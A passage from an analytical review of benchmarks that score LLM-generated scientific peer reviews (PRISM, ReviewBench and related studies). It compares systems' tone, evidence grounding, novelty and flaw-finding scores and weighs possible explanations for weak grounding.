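| TreeReview | 0.811 | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.972 | 0.485 |

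**Novelty.** The judge extracts every statement in the review about whether the paper is new, and a program searches an online database for related papers. The judge scores each statement against each related paper, from −2 (the related paper contradicts the statement or offers no support) to +2 (it supports the statement). A statement's score is the average over the three most relevant papers, weighted by relevance. PRISM then averages over all statements, adds 2 and divides by 4 to get a result between 0 and 1. The reviewer doesn't need to have cited any of the related papers.

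An example from Loc and colleagues shows how little this can mean. One reviewer called a paper's techniques well known, and another called them novel. The search returned the same three papers for both statements, and the judge scored the papers −2, +2 and +2 each time. Both statements therefore averaged 0.67 on the scale from −2 to +2, although they contradict each other.

SEA's lead on novelty also deserves caution. SEA called the work novel in 79 percent of its statements, compared with 59 percent for humans, and rarely speculated. In another case study, a human reviewer suspected that a paper's training data overlapped with its test data. The concern was reasonable, but it lowered the human score because none of the retrieved papers could confirm it. Loc and colleagues say that the measure does not establish whether a paper is new, or whether SEA is the better reviewer.

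The judge collects the criticisms from human and AI reviews and checks each one against the paper. It discards invalid criticisms and labels a valid one critical if fixing the flaw would require new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims. Recall is the share of the flaws on this combined list that a reviewer found. Reviewer2 found 59 percent of the critical flaws, compared with 34 percent for humans.

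This measure uses the paper, so it is more informative about substance than the depth score. But a reviewer's own valid criticisms go on the common list, so a system that produces many criticisms, as Reviewer2 does, raises its own recall and lowers the other reviewers'. The measure doesn't count flaws that no reviewer noticed.

About 3 percent of Reviewer2's criticisms were invalid, compared with about 18 percent of CycleReviewer's. One of Reviewer2's invalid criticisms was that a paper did not adequately explain the cost of its method, although the paper gave training times for that method and a competitor. Loc and colleagues also report that no reviewer, human or AI, invented a critical flaw. That may simply be because they instructed the judge to decide how serious a flaw is only if it is valid.

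Human reviewers found a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones. None of the five systems showed a significant difference between the two groups.

**Order of flaws.** A good review should put serious problems first. PRISM gives critical flaws a weight of 2 and minor flaws a weight of 1, divides each weight by log₂(position + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the sum for the best possible order. For a review with two critical and two minor flaws, the best order gives 2/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 1/2.32 = 4.19. Putting both minor flaws first gives 1/1 + 1/1.58 + 2/2 + 2/2.32 = 3.49, so the score is 3.49/4.19 = 0.83.

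The worst order of these four flaws therefore still scores 3.49/4.19, or 0.83. If all the flaws are equally serious, every order scores 1. The scores of about 0.97 for all six kinds of reviewer are thus weak support for Loc and colleagues' view that ranking flaws is "a solved problem".

**Constructiveness.** The judge splits the review into comments and gives each one 0 to 2 points on five qualities: whether the authors can act on it, whether it is specific, justified, and respectful in tone, and whether it proposes a solution. The review's score is the average total per comment, divided by 10. Pointing to an exact equation counts as *specificity*, and giving reasons for a criticism counts as *justification*.

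In *PRISM*'s results, DeepReview scored higher than human reviewers on constructiveness (0.634 versus 0.566), with a significant lead at all five venues. Reviewer2 was also slightly ahead of humans on average, and significantly ahead at ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which states that all the systems still trail human reviewers on this dimension. The project page from VinUniversity, where most of the researchers work, agrees with the results in placing DeepReview above the human baseline.

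DeepReview ranks first for constructiveness, mainly because of its practical advice. Its comments averaged 0.78 out of 2 for solutions, compared with 0.47 for humans, and also scored higher on whether authors could act on them. But it gave fewer reasons for its comments than human reviewers did, averaging 0.58 for justification compared with their 0.76.

PRISM's justification scores also conflict with its depth scores, so which system appears to support its comments best depends on the measure. CycleReviewer has the highest share of premises of any reviewer but the lowest justification score, 0.33. Its comments are also the most specific, at 1.90 out of 2, so it often says where a problem is without explaining why it is a problem. Reviewer2 has a low share of premises but the highest justification score, 0.94, and Loc and colleagues suspect that its wordiness partly explains that score.

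Loc and colleagues repeated the scoring for 250 of the papers with a second judge, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. They report that the order of the reviewers stayed consistent, but the scores changed considerably. SEA's novelty score fell from 0.84 to 0.73, a larger change than the gap between the best and worst reviewers in the main results. DeepReview and Reviewer2 were 0.06 apart on constructiveness with the first judge and nearly tied with the second, so small gaps in these tables are not a good reason to prefer one system over another.

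### The same false criticism under each scheme

The schemes differ most clearly in how they treat a criticism that is specific but false, such as the complaint about Eq. 4 when applied to the later version of SqueezeLLM.

| Scheme and measure | What counts as evidence or depth | Effect of a false but specific criticism |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewBench, evidence-based critique | Criticisms that rest on checkable content of the paper | A score of 0 if the error is material, plus a penalty for the false claim |
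| *TreeReview*, evidence support | Faithful references to examples, sections or data in the paper | A lower mark, by an amount left to the judge |
| Kirtani and colleagues, depth | Detailed discussion of literature, logic, methods, results and theory | No set deduction; the separate correctness score should fall |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, weakness recall and precision | A match with a human reviewer's point | Credit if a human made the same mistake; otherwise lower precision |
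| Loc and colleagues, depth | Premises that point to the manuscript or, for twice the credit, to outside literature | None |
| Loc and colleagues, justification | Reasons or evidence for a comment | None, unless the reasoning itself looks weak |

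## Which dimensions do models pass and fail on these checklists?

On ReviewBench, language models almost always write politely and often write clearly, but they rarely support their criticisms with evidence from the paper. GPT-4.1 averages 1.999 out of 2 for tone, 1.63 for clarity and 0.11 for evidence-based critique. The older GPT-4o averages 0.002 for evidence.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones write much better reviews. In *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026), evaluators compared AI reviews with human reviews of the same papers, on a scale where 0.5 means neither did better. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together scored 0.53, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.88.

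### The scores

Li and colleagues tested three families of systems besides their own:

- **One-pass models:** GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba.
- **Agentic frameworks:** AgentReview, in which copies of a model play reviewers, authors and area chairs, and the reviewing component of the AI Scientist. Both ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1.
- **Fine-tuned reviewers:** CycleReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 that learned to predict ratings and write feedback, and DeepReviewer, a version of Phi-4 that learned from long, written-out reasoning about papers.

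The table gives the average score on each dimension. The maximum is 2, except for false claims, where the best possible score is 0.

| System | Tone | Core contribution | Clarity | Completeness | Results | Comparison | Evidence | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | −0.12 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 7.66 |
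| QwQ-32B | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 7.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 7.80 |
| AgentReview, GPT-4o | 1.88 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 4.87 |
| AgentReview, GPT-4.1 | 1.98 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 4.96 |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 1.95 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.21 | 3.68 |
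| AI Scientist, GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 7.09 |
| CycleReviewer, 8B | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.45 | 3.10 |
| CycleReviewer, 70B | 1.85 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.64 | 3.52 |
| DeepReviewer, 7B | 1.94 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.40 | 6.32 |
| DeepReviewer, 14B | 1.99 | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.19 | 7.90 |

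In Li and colleagues' main table, the eight scores in each of the four agentic framework rows don't add up to the stated total. For example, AgentReview's scores on GPT-4o add up to 5.30, but the stated total is 4.87. For the two GPT-4o versions, the table above uses scores from an appendix, which differ from the main table's and do add up to the stated totals.

Only the main table gives figures for the GPT-4.1 versions, and their sums differ from the totals by 0.18 for AgentReview and 0.04 for AI Scientist. Nearly all the table's entries for the frameworks are exact hundredths, so they may come from a trial on 100 papers, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

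The discrepancy between the main table and the appendix matters most for evidence. AgentReview on GPT-4o scores 0.125 on evidence in the main table, slightly better than GPT-4.1 on its own, but 0.035 in the appendix.

### How to read an average

Because the judge gives only 0, 1 or 2, an average sets limits on how many reviews can have earned points. Let *a* be the share of reviews that score 1 and *b* the share that score 2. The average is then

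m = a + 2b

and the share of reviews that earn anything at all is a + b, or m − b. If no review scores 2, this share equals m. If every review that earns anything scores 2, it is m/2. The true share must lie between these two values.

GPT-4.1's reviews averaged 0.107 for evidence, so between 5 and 11 percent of them earned any points. With roughly 1,300 papers in the benchmark, that is about 70 to 140 reviews.

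When an average is above 1, the share of reviews with full marks must be at least the average minus 1, because every other review scores at most 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.63 for clarity, so between 63 and 82 percent of its reviews got full marks.

| Dimension (GPT-4.1) | Average | Reviews with any points | Reviews with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive tone | 1.999 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
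| Core contribution accuracy | 1.757 | 88–100% | 76–88% |
| Critique clarity | 1.633 | 82–100% | 63–82% |
| Completeness coverage | 1.168 | 58–100% | 17–58% |
| Results interpretation | 0.697 | 35–70% | 0–35% |
| Comparative analysis | 0.341 | 17–34% | 0–17% |
| Evidence-based critique | 0.107 | 5–11% | 0–5% |

Only a few reviews kept the most extreme averages from being perfect or zero. GPT-4.1's average for tone was 0.0008 short of perfect, or about one point across 1,300 papers, so probably one review lost a point and the rest got full marks. GPT-4o's average of 0.0024 for evidence amounts to about three points in total, from two or three reviews.

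The same calculation applies to false claims, with the signs reversed. The judge found this fault in 2 to 4 percent of GPT-4.1's reviews and 32 to 64 percent of the larger CycleReviewer's.

A review can score 0 for evidence because of a material error, but this probably explains few of GPT-4.1's zeros, since the judge rarely caught it making false claims. The score shows that at least 89 percent of the reviews fell short of the checklist on evidence, but some of them may well contain one or two criticisms with a proper evidence anchor, which is too few to earn a point.

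### Almost the same order in every system

The order of the dimensions hardly changes from system to system. In all twelve rows, tone has the highest score. Completeness comes fourth, followed by results interpretation, comparative analysis and finally evidence. Only core contribution accuracy and clarity trade places, with clarity ahead in both versions of AgentReview and in the larger DeepReviewer. (With the main table's figures for AgentReview on GPT-4o, evidence would come narrowly ahead of comparative analysis.)

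GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both score close to the maximum on tone, but GPT-4o averages 1.05 on clarity, about half the maximum. Li and colleagues describe both models as close to the maximum on surface qualities such as tone and clarity, which overstates GPT-4.1's clarity and is wrong about GPT-4o's. Fluent prose is not enough for a high clarity score, because the checklist requires that authors can tell what to change and how.

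Completeness scores are middling overall but differ clearly between systems. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and both DeepReviewers score above 1, while GPT-4o and CycleReviewer score about 0.3 or less. A model can do fairly well on completeness without citing anything.

In Li and colleagues' case study, for example, the larger DeepReviewer reviewed the paper on SEA, an attention method. The review lists seven weaknesses, covering topics including the network design, loss functions, choice of benchmarks and running costs, but it does not refer to any section, table, figure or equation by number. Li and colleagues do not print the scores for this review, but a review like it could earn points for completeness and few or none for evidence.

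Newer models improved much more on the middle dimensions than on evidence. GPT-4.1's total is 3.09 points higher than GPT-4o's:

| Dimension | Gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Completeness coverage | 0.84 |
| Results interpretation | 0.59 |
| Critique clarity | 0.58 |
| Core contribution accuracy | 0.56 |
| Comparative analysis | 0.31 |
| Evidence-based critique | 0.11 |
| False or contradictory claims | 0.08 |
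| Constructive tone | 0.02 |

Evidence therefore accounts for only about 3 percent of the gain, although it was the dimension with the most room for improvement.

GPT-4.1 also made fewer false claims than GPT-4o, even though its reviews discussed results and comparisons far more often. GPT-4o's reviews were vague and almost never earned a point for evidence, yet they lost about three times as many points for false claims.

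For the AI Scientist on GPT-4o and the smaller CycleReviewer, more than half of the total comes from tone alone.

### What agents and fine-tuning change

Putting a model into an agentic framework usually lowered its total score. GPT-4.1 scored 7.66 on its own, 7.09 in the AI Scientist and 4.96 in AgentReview. GPT-4o scored 4.58 on its own, 3.68 in the AI Scientist and 4.87 in AgentReview.

With GPT-4o, AgentReview raised the completeness score from 0.33 to 0.56 and clarity from 1.05 to 1.22, but evidence stayed close to zero. These results are less surprising given that AgentReview was designed to simulate peer review and study matters such as reviewer bias. Having models act out a discussion does not necessarily make any of them reread the paper's tables.

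The two fine-tuned reviewers, CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer, differ much more in the text of their reviews than in their ratings. CycleReviewer has the lowest scores for tone and makes the most false claims, and its larger version makes more of them than the smaller one. The text of its reviews scored 3.52 in total, compared with 6.32 for DeepReviewer. Its ratings were nearly as accurate as DeepReviewer's, though, so a system can apparently learn which papers get high ratings without learning to explain why. The 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer missed the average human rating by 1.06 points on average, and the smaller DeepReviewer missed it by 0.94.

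The larger DeepReviewer has the best evidence score in the table, 0.35, so between 18 and 35 percent of its reviews earned any points. This is more than three times GPT-4.1's average, but still less than a fifth of the maximum. There are also two reasons not to credit fine-tuning with the whole improvement:

- Li and colleagues did not test Phi-4 or Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning, so there is no starting point to compare with.
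- DeepReviewer's developers also compiled DeepReview-13K, the collection from which ReviewBench takes its papers. Li and colleagues state that they kept the benchmark's papers out of their own model's training data, but they give no such assurance for DeepReviewer. It may have seen some of the papers, and their human reviews, in training.

Fine-tuned models may also do worse on papers from conferences they weren't trained on. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter drafting model on ICLR reviews. It scored 7.78 on ICLR papers, with checklists based on a single human review, and 6.94 on papers from venues such as NeurIPS and CVPR. Its average score for false claims at the other venues was −0.51, so the judge found a fault in at least a quarter of those reviews. Garbled text may explain some of the drop, because the researchers converted those papers from PDF with text-recognition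 software and had to clean up its errors.

The best systems' total scores are too close to support a ranking. The larger version of DeepReviewer scored 7.90, Qwen3-32B 7.80 and GPT-4.1 7.66. In a separate test on a random 500 of the papers, the same DeepReviewer scored 7.70, a drop almost as large as the gap between first and third place. Scores on individual dimensions are more informative. DeepReviewer gives evidence more often than GPT-4.1 but also makes more false claims.

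### No human reviews for comparison

Li and colleagues did not score any human reviews on this scale. Their experts marked reviews of 120 papers, but the researchers' own system, ReviewGrounder, wrote all of those reviews. The table therefore shows how far models fall short of a checklist, but not how they compare with human reviewers.

This weakens the paper's conclusion that a review written in one pass "fails to meet the requirements of rigorous academic peer review". Most human reviewers might fail to meet them too. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), which uses a different measure, human referees supported only 45.2 percent of their findings with evidence from the paper under review, compared with 2.2 percent for an AI reviewer. The human figure suggests that human reviewers would not get full marks for evidence either.

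A single human reviewer would probably also lose points for completeness, because the checklist combines the concerns of at least three reviewers. Someone who writes a careful report about a faulty proof, for example, may have nothing to add on related work.

The missing scores also make it harder to explain why the order of the dimensions is so similar across systems. The systems may all have the same weaknesses, but they also share the same judge and checklists. If the judge is stricter about evidence than about clarity, every system will score lower on evidence. The evidence standard is achievable, since ReviewGrounder averages well above 1 on it. It is unknown whether an ordinary ICLR reviewer would score 0.3 or 1.5.

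Scoring a human review on these checklists would not be difficult. Every paper in the benchmark has at least three human reviews, so researchers could set one aside, build the checklist from the others, and have the judge score the first against it. Including that review in the checklist would give the human reviewer an unfair advantage over the models. Li and colleagues have already shown that a checklist can be built from a single review, so the remaining reviews should be enough.

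### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on this benchmark. Li and colleagues list only the original systems on their project page. Searches for newer results can turn up a separate framework with the same name. *ReviewBench: An Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Human and AI Manuscript Review* covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and human reviewers, but it sorts their comments by qualities such as structure and impact and does not use the eight dimensions.

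Other studies include some of the older systems alongside newer models. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), for example, includes Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepReviewer as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But it measures correctness by how well a comment agrees with human opinions, so its scores cannot fill the gap.

*RubricReviewer* (2026) is the closest thing to a later run. It tests GPT-5.2 and most of the same rival systems on 200 ICLR 2025 papers from DeepReview-13K. GPT-5.2 first splits the human reviews into single points and identifies the criterion behind each one, such as whether the experiments include enough baselines. The researchers then measure how many of these criteria a system's review also addresses, and on how many it reaches the same verdict as the human reviewers for overlapping reasons.

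| System | Human criteria addressed | Same verdict, overlapping reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-5.2 | 38.4% | 22.5% |
| AgentReview, GPT-5.2 | 45.2% | 24.7% |
| CycleReviewer, 70B | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepReviewer, 14B | 44.0% | 21.3% |

Both agentic frameworks do better here than the model on its own, the opposite of the GPT-4.1 result on Li and colleagues' checklists. This is partly because the measure does not penalise a review for raising extra points, and AgentReview addressed 13.5 criteria per paper, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5.2 in one pass. DeepReviewer, a much smaller and older model, also beats one-pass GPT-5.2, perhaps because it learned from ICLR reviews which topics reviewers there tend to raise.

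As with other measures of agreement with human reviewers, a criticism can count as a match without citing the paper, so these results do not show how GPT-5.2 would score on evidence.

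## Why are tone and clarity easy for models, and grounding in the paper hard?

Complaints about generic criticism predate ReviewBench. Li and colleagues cite Liang, Zhang and colleagues, who in 2024 described template-like comments such as "add experiments on more data sets". *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) calls LLM-written reviews superficial and often "paper-unspecific", meaning the same comment would fit many papers. The models in that study also tended to contradict themselves and credit authors with claims they never made. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of review statements unsupported by the paper under review, still lists factual grounding as a challenge for LLM reviewers.

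Li and colleagues' case study of the SEA paper gives a good example of the difference between generic and anchored criticism. SEA saves computation by keeping only some entries of a large matrix, and a setting called *k* controls how many. Both reviews criticise the way the paper handles *k*:

- **Generic (DeepReviewer-14B):** The paper "does not provide a detailed analysis" of how *k* affects accuracy and efficiency, or explain how to choose it.
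- **Anchored (ReviewGrounder):** One table compares ways of grouping the entries, and Section 4.3 reports results for different values of *k*, but the paper gives no procedure for choosing *k* for a new task.

The generic version would fit almost any method with an adjustable setting. It also appears partly wrong, since accuracy improved as *k* increased in experiments mentioned in ReviewGrounder's summary. The last item on DeepReviewer-14B's list of weaknesses contains "does not provide" 13 times.

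There are at least six plausible explanations for the gap between tone and evidence, and several may be true at once.

| Possible explanation | What should happen if it is right | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone depends only on the review, but grounding also depends on the paper | A model can write a fluent review without a paper | Yes, with an empty paper |
| The rubric is stricter about evidence than about tone | Partial credit would narrow the gap | Apparently not |
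| Prompts do not ask for evidence or checking | Asking for it would help | Yes, for checking |
| Models copy the form of human reviews | Training on well-evidenced reviews would help | Not in isolation |
| Conversion to plain text damages tables and removes figures | Adding images would help | Yes for figures, hardly for damaged tables |
| Models lose track of long papers | Longer papers would attract more false claims of absence | Only indirectly |

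### A polite review does not require a paper

A judge can score tone, and for the most part clarity, by reading only the review. "Please add error bars to Table 2" is polite and clear whether or not Table 2 already has them. To score evidence, the judge has to find Table 2 in a long paper and check it. A model has to do the same to write a well-grounded review.

*Are We There Yet?* (2024) tested whether a model can sound like a reviewer without a paper's content by giving three review systems an empty paper. One of them still wrote a fluent review.

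Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a milder form of the same problem. The study used two open models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Alharbi instructed the models to write "not assessable" in the field for comments on figures when they received only a paper's text. Half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway, although some descriptions may have come from captions in the text.

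This explanation is incomplete, because core contribution accuracy also depends on the paper, and GPT-4.1 scores well on it. The difference may be that authors state their contributions in the abstract and introduction, where a model can paraphrase them, but don't usually list the problems they overlooked.

### Models describe papers better than they criticise them

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, compared how humans and models describe and criticise papers. They collected 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and had five models write the same number: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. They kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and sorted them by rating into good, borderline and weak.

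Their first measure was semantic similarity. A language model turns each part of a review, and each section of the paper, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists **r** and **s** is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim = (**r** · **s**) / (|**r**| |**s**|)

A higher value means the two texts are closer in meaning. In both human and model reviews, summaries and strengths were closer to the paper than weaknesses and questions were. The models' summaries and strengths were generally closer than the human ones, probably because the models paraphrase more.

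For the second measure, a program turned each part of a review into a *knowledge graph*, a network of scientific terms (entities) and the relations between them. For example, it might extract the entities "perplexity" and "GPTQ" and one relation from the made-up sentence "The authors use perplexity to evaluate GPTQ". The table gives the average number of entities for the ICLR 2025 papers.

| Part of the review | Reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
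|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Humans | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Strengths | GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| Weaknesses | Humans | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses | GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

When describing weaknesses, human reviewers named 50 percent more entities for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o named only 5.7 percent more. As a result, GPT-4o named 71 percent fewer entities than humans did for weak papers, where criticism matters most. The 59 percent shortfall reported in the study's abstract is the figure for good papers.

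Li, Xiao and colleagues also checked which entities in the reviews appear in the paper under review. In one group of papers, which they label ICLR 2025 in one place and NeurIPS 2023 in another, GPT-4o stayed closer to the paper than human reviewers did when summarising it, but moved further from it when criticising it. GPT-4o's summaries contained 24 entities from outside the paper for every 100 from inside it, compared with 41 for humans. The weaknesses it listed contained 98, compared with 69 for humans.

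These counts are only indirect evidence about grounding. An entity from outside the paper can be useful, such as a competing method the authors should have tested. A longer list of weaknesses usually names more entities, and the count doesn't depend on whether the criticisms are true. Some models occasionally exceeded the human counts for weaknesses, so GPT-4o's results don't apply equally to all five models.

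Models can also notice a problem but misjudge what kind of problem it is. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), researchers altered papers to leave details of the method unexplained. The model sometimes treated this as a fault in the presentation, when it made the method harder to trust. A review like that can be clear and polite, but it asks the authors for better writing instead of the missing details.

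### The scoring rule is harder on evidence

ReviewBench's checklists require little on tone but can list several specific points on evidence, and a review must cover at least half of those points to score 1. Part of the gap between tone and grounding scores may therefore come from the rubric.

Suppose a checklist has six points, a review covers each with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the judge gives 0 for fewer than three. If the review makes no material errors, its average score is

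P(3, 4 or 5 points) + 2 × P(6 points)

With *q* = 0.2, this comes to 0.10, close to GPT-4.1's actual average of 0.11 for evidence. If the judge gave credit in proportion to the points covered, the same review would average 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With *q* = 0.8, the average would be 1.25 under the first rule and 1.6 under the proportional one.

The actual rule therefore gives a model that covers one point in five almost the same score as one that covers none. But even 0.4 is far below the 2.0 that GPT-4.1 gets for tone, so the rule probably explains only part of the gap. *PaperDoctor* used a different measure, and its AI reviewer also rarely gave evidence.

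Losing all credit for a material error probably has little effect on GPT-4.1's scores, but it could affect CycleReviewer's more, since CycleReviewer makes far more false claims. Rescoring the existing reviews with partial credit would show how much these rules affect the scores, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this.

### Prompts often do not ask for evidence

Some reviews may lack evidence because their prompts don't require it. The prompt in Li, Xiao and colleagues' study describes the weaknesses section only as "Reasons you might reject the paper". The prompt for ReviewGrounder's first drafts calls for a "thorough and balanced evaluation". A model can follow either instruction without citing evidence from the paper.

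To test a related change to the prompt, Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. Some were simple contradictions, such as an abstract that claims a 2.5-fold speedup when the results report 2.25. Others reversed a trend, so that the text said accuracy falls with depth when the tables showed it rising. A review got credit for an error only if it correctly located and described the error and quoted evidence.

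With the ordinary prompt, the models found 12.1 percent of the errors. Alharbi then added an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the images. This raised the share to 22.2 percent.

| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
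| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Pixtral-Large was also the judge, so it could have favoured its own reviews. However, Alharbi checked 63 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92 percent of them, at similar rates for both reviewers.

*FLAWS* (2025) describes a similar 2023 result by Liu and Shah. Their models were poor at finding flaws when asked for a complete review, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors.

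The prompt is part of the explanation, but better instructions leave most of the problem unsolved. Alharbi's models still missed 78 percent of the errors when instructed to check. With the ordinary prompt, which already asked for the location of every strength and weakness, neither model found any of the reversed trends. Asking for locations did not make the models compare one part of a paper with another.

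A model must also be able to follow the instruction. ReviewGrounder's final prompt requires an anchor for every major criticism. The system averages 1.48 for evidence when GPT-OSS-120B carries out the steps after the first draft, but when Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, for those steps, the average fell to 0.15.

### Human reviews are poor training material for checking

A human reviewer who writes "the ablations are insufficient" may have spent an hour reading the experiments, but only the sentence appears in the review. A model trained on such reviews can learn to write that sentence without learning to read the experiments. *PaperDoctor* reports that many of the findings in human reviews also come without evidence.

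Wu and colleagues similarly write in their survey that fine-tuning on examples "primarily teaches models stylistic and structural conventions". DeepReviewer-14B's tendency to write that it agrees with reviewers who do not exist looks like one such convention. The model may have picked it up from training texts that discussed several reviews together.

The ReviewBench scores only partly support this explanation. CycleReviewer was trained on human reviews and, as one would expect, scores close to zero for evidence. But DeepReviewer-14B was also trained on material based on human reviews, and it scores higher than the general-purpose models. GPT-4o was not specially trained to review papers, and it also scores close to zero. Training on reviews therefore cannot be the main reason general-purpose models give so little evidence, unless they picked up the same habits from reviews on the public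 web.

The effect of copying human reviews remains a conjecture, because no one seems to have published a proper test of it. Such a test would involve training two copies of a model on reviews of the same papers, one on reviews that cite evidence from the paper and the other on reviews that don't.

### Figures and damaged tables

Many reviewing systems first convert a paper's PDF into plain text, which removes the figures and can scramble the rows and columns of tables. If lost figures and tables were the main obstacle, models should write better criticism when they also receive images.

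*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 240 papers from 17 fields, from computer vision to economics. It compared three forms of input: text alone, text with images of the figures and tables, and an image of every page. Not all of the models could read images.

In one of the study's 13 tasks, a model lists a paper's weaknesses, and an LLM judge scores how similar they are to those that human reviewers raised. These are the results for four of the models that handled all three forms, where a higher score is better:

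| Model | Text only | Text and images | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.87 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.05 | 3.09 | 2.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.29 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

Adding images raised the scores of two models by 0.04 points and lowered the scores of the other two. All four models scored lower with page images than with plain text.

Gao and colleagues' group averages overstate the harm from adding images. Their large models average 2.91 with text and 2.78 with text and images, but the first average includes two DeepSeek models that took only text. The three models in both averages drop from 2.84 to 2.78.

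Alharbi's errors are a more direct test than similarity to human reviews, which doesn't measure evidence. They also give no sign that figures help. With the ordinary prompt, both models found fewer errors when they received figures. Neither model reliably caught the nine errors that were visible only in a figure.

For these models, then, missing figures probably explain little of the gap. A model that reads images better might still benefit from them.

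Damaged tables are harder to rule out as a cause. Gao and colleagues included images of tables, but neither study gave a model clean and scrambled text versions of the same table. On ReviewBench, damaged text cannot be the main problem, because ReviewGrounder produced well-evidenced criticism from the same paper text as the other systems.

### Long papers and false claims of absence

A model may also miss a passage in a long paper and then write that the paper lacks that content. If so, this error should be more common with longer papers, or when the passage is in an appendix.

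The available evidence is mostly about ratings. *Are We There Yet?* tested LLM reviewers on 1,000 papers and found that they tended to favour longer ones. Gao and colleagues found the same tendency, which did not match human ratings well. This bias shows that length affects the models' judgment, but not that they missed anything in the text.

Gao and colleagues also shortened the input by removing the reference list, which comes closer to testing the effect of length. For DeepSeek-V3, the average error of its step-by-step ratings fell slightly, from 3.74 to 3.70. The error of its direct ratings rose from 3.26 to 3.37, and its accuracy in predicting decisions from human reviews fell from 83 to 75 percent. These mixed results give little support to the idea that shortening the input solves the problem, and none of them measures evidence.

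False claims that something is missing can also have a cause unrelated to length. DeepReviewer-14B's review of the SEA paper criticizes it for not comparing its method's memory use with that of other efficient methods. Yet the same review lists as a strength that the method matches or beats those competitors "while also using less memory". The model had apparently processed the comparison, so the criticism looks more like a stock phrase than a failure to find the passage.

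Researchers could test whether a model wrongly calls an experiment missing because it lost track of the paper or because it used stock phrases. They could put the same experiment in the main text of one copy of a paper and in a long appendix of another, then count how often the model makes this error on each copy. Errors should be more common on the appendix copy if the model lost track of the paper, and about equally common on both if it used stock phrases.

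## Why does comparison with baselines and earlier work stay weak?

Reviewers compare a paper with other research in two ways. They check the comparisons that the authors report, and they judge *novelty*, which is whether the paper's ideas are new. ReviewBench's comparative analysis dimension mainly covers the comparisons inside the paper. Models do poorly at both tasks, but the causes seem to differ, and so do the typical errors. The comments in this table are invented and concern SqueezeLLM:

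| | Discussing the paper's own comparisons | Judging novelty |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer has to read | The paper, especially its results tables | The paper and earlier publications |
| A useful comment | Says correctly how the method performs against RTN, GPTQ, AWQ and SpQR | Names an earlier method that also favours sensitive weights, and asks how this one differs |
| A typical error | "The paper does not compare its method with SpQR", although it does | "The choice of rounding values is highly original", based only on the authors' description |

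The authors can refute the SpQR comment by pointing to their results. The comment on originality is harder to answer because it may be true, even though the reviewer has no grounds for it. Li and colleagues cite *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* and *Are We There Yet?* for the observation that LLM reviewers accept authors' claims of novelty without properly checking them.

Some comments need both kinds of reading. To request a comparison with an overlooked method, a reviewer must know the method and check that it is missing from the paper.

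### The weakest dimension of the strongest system

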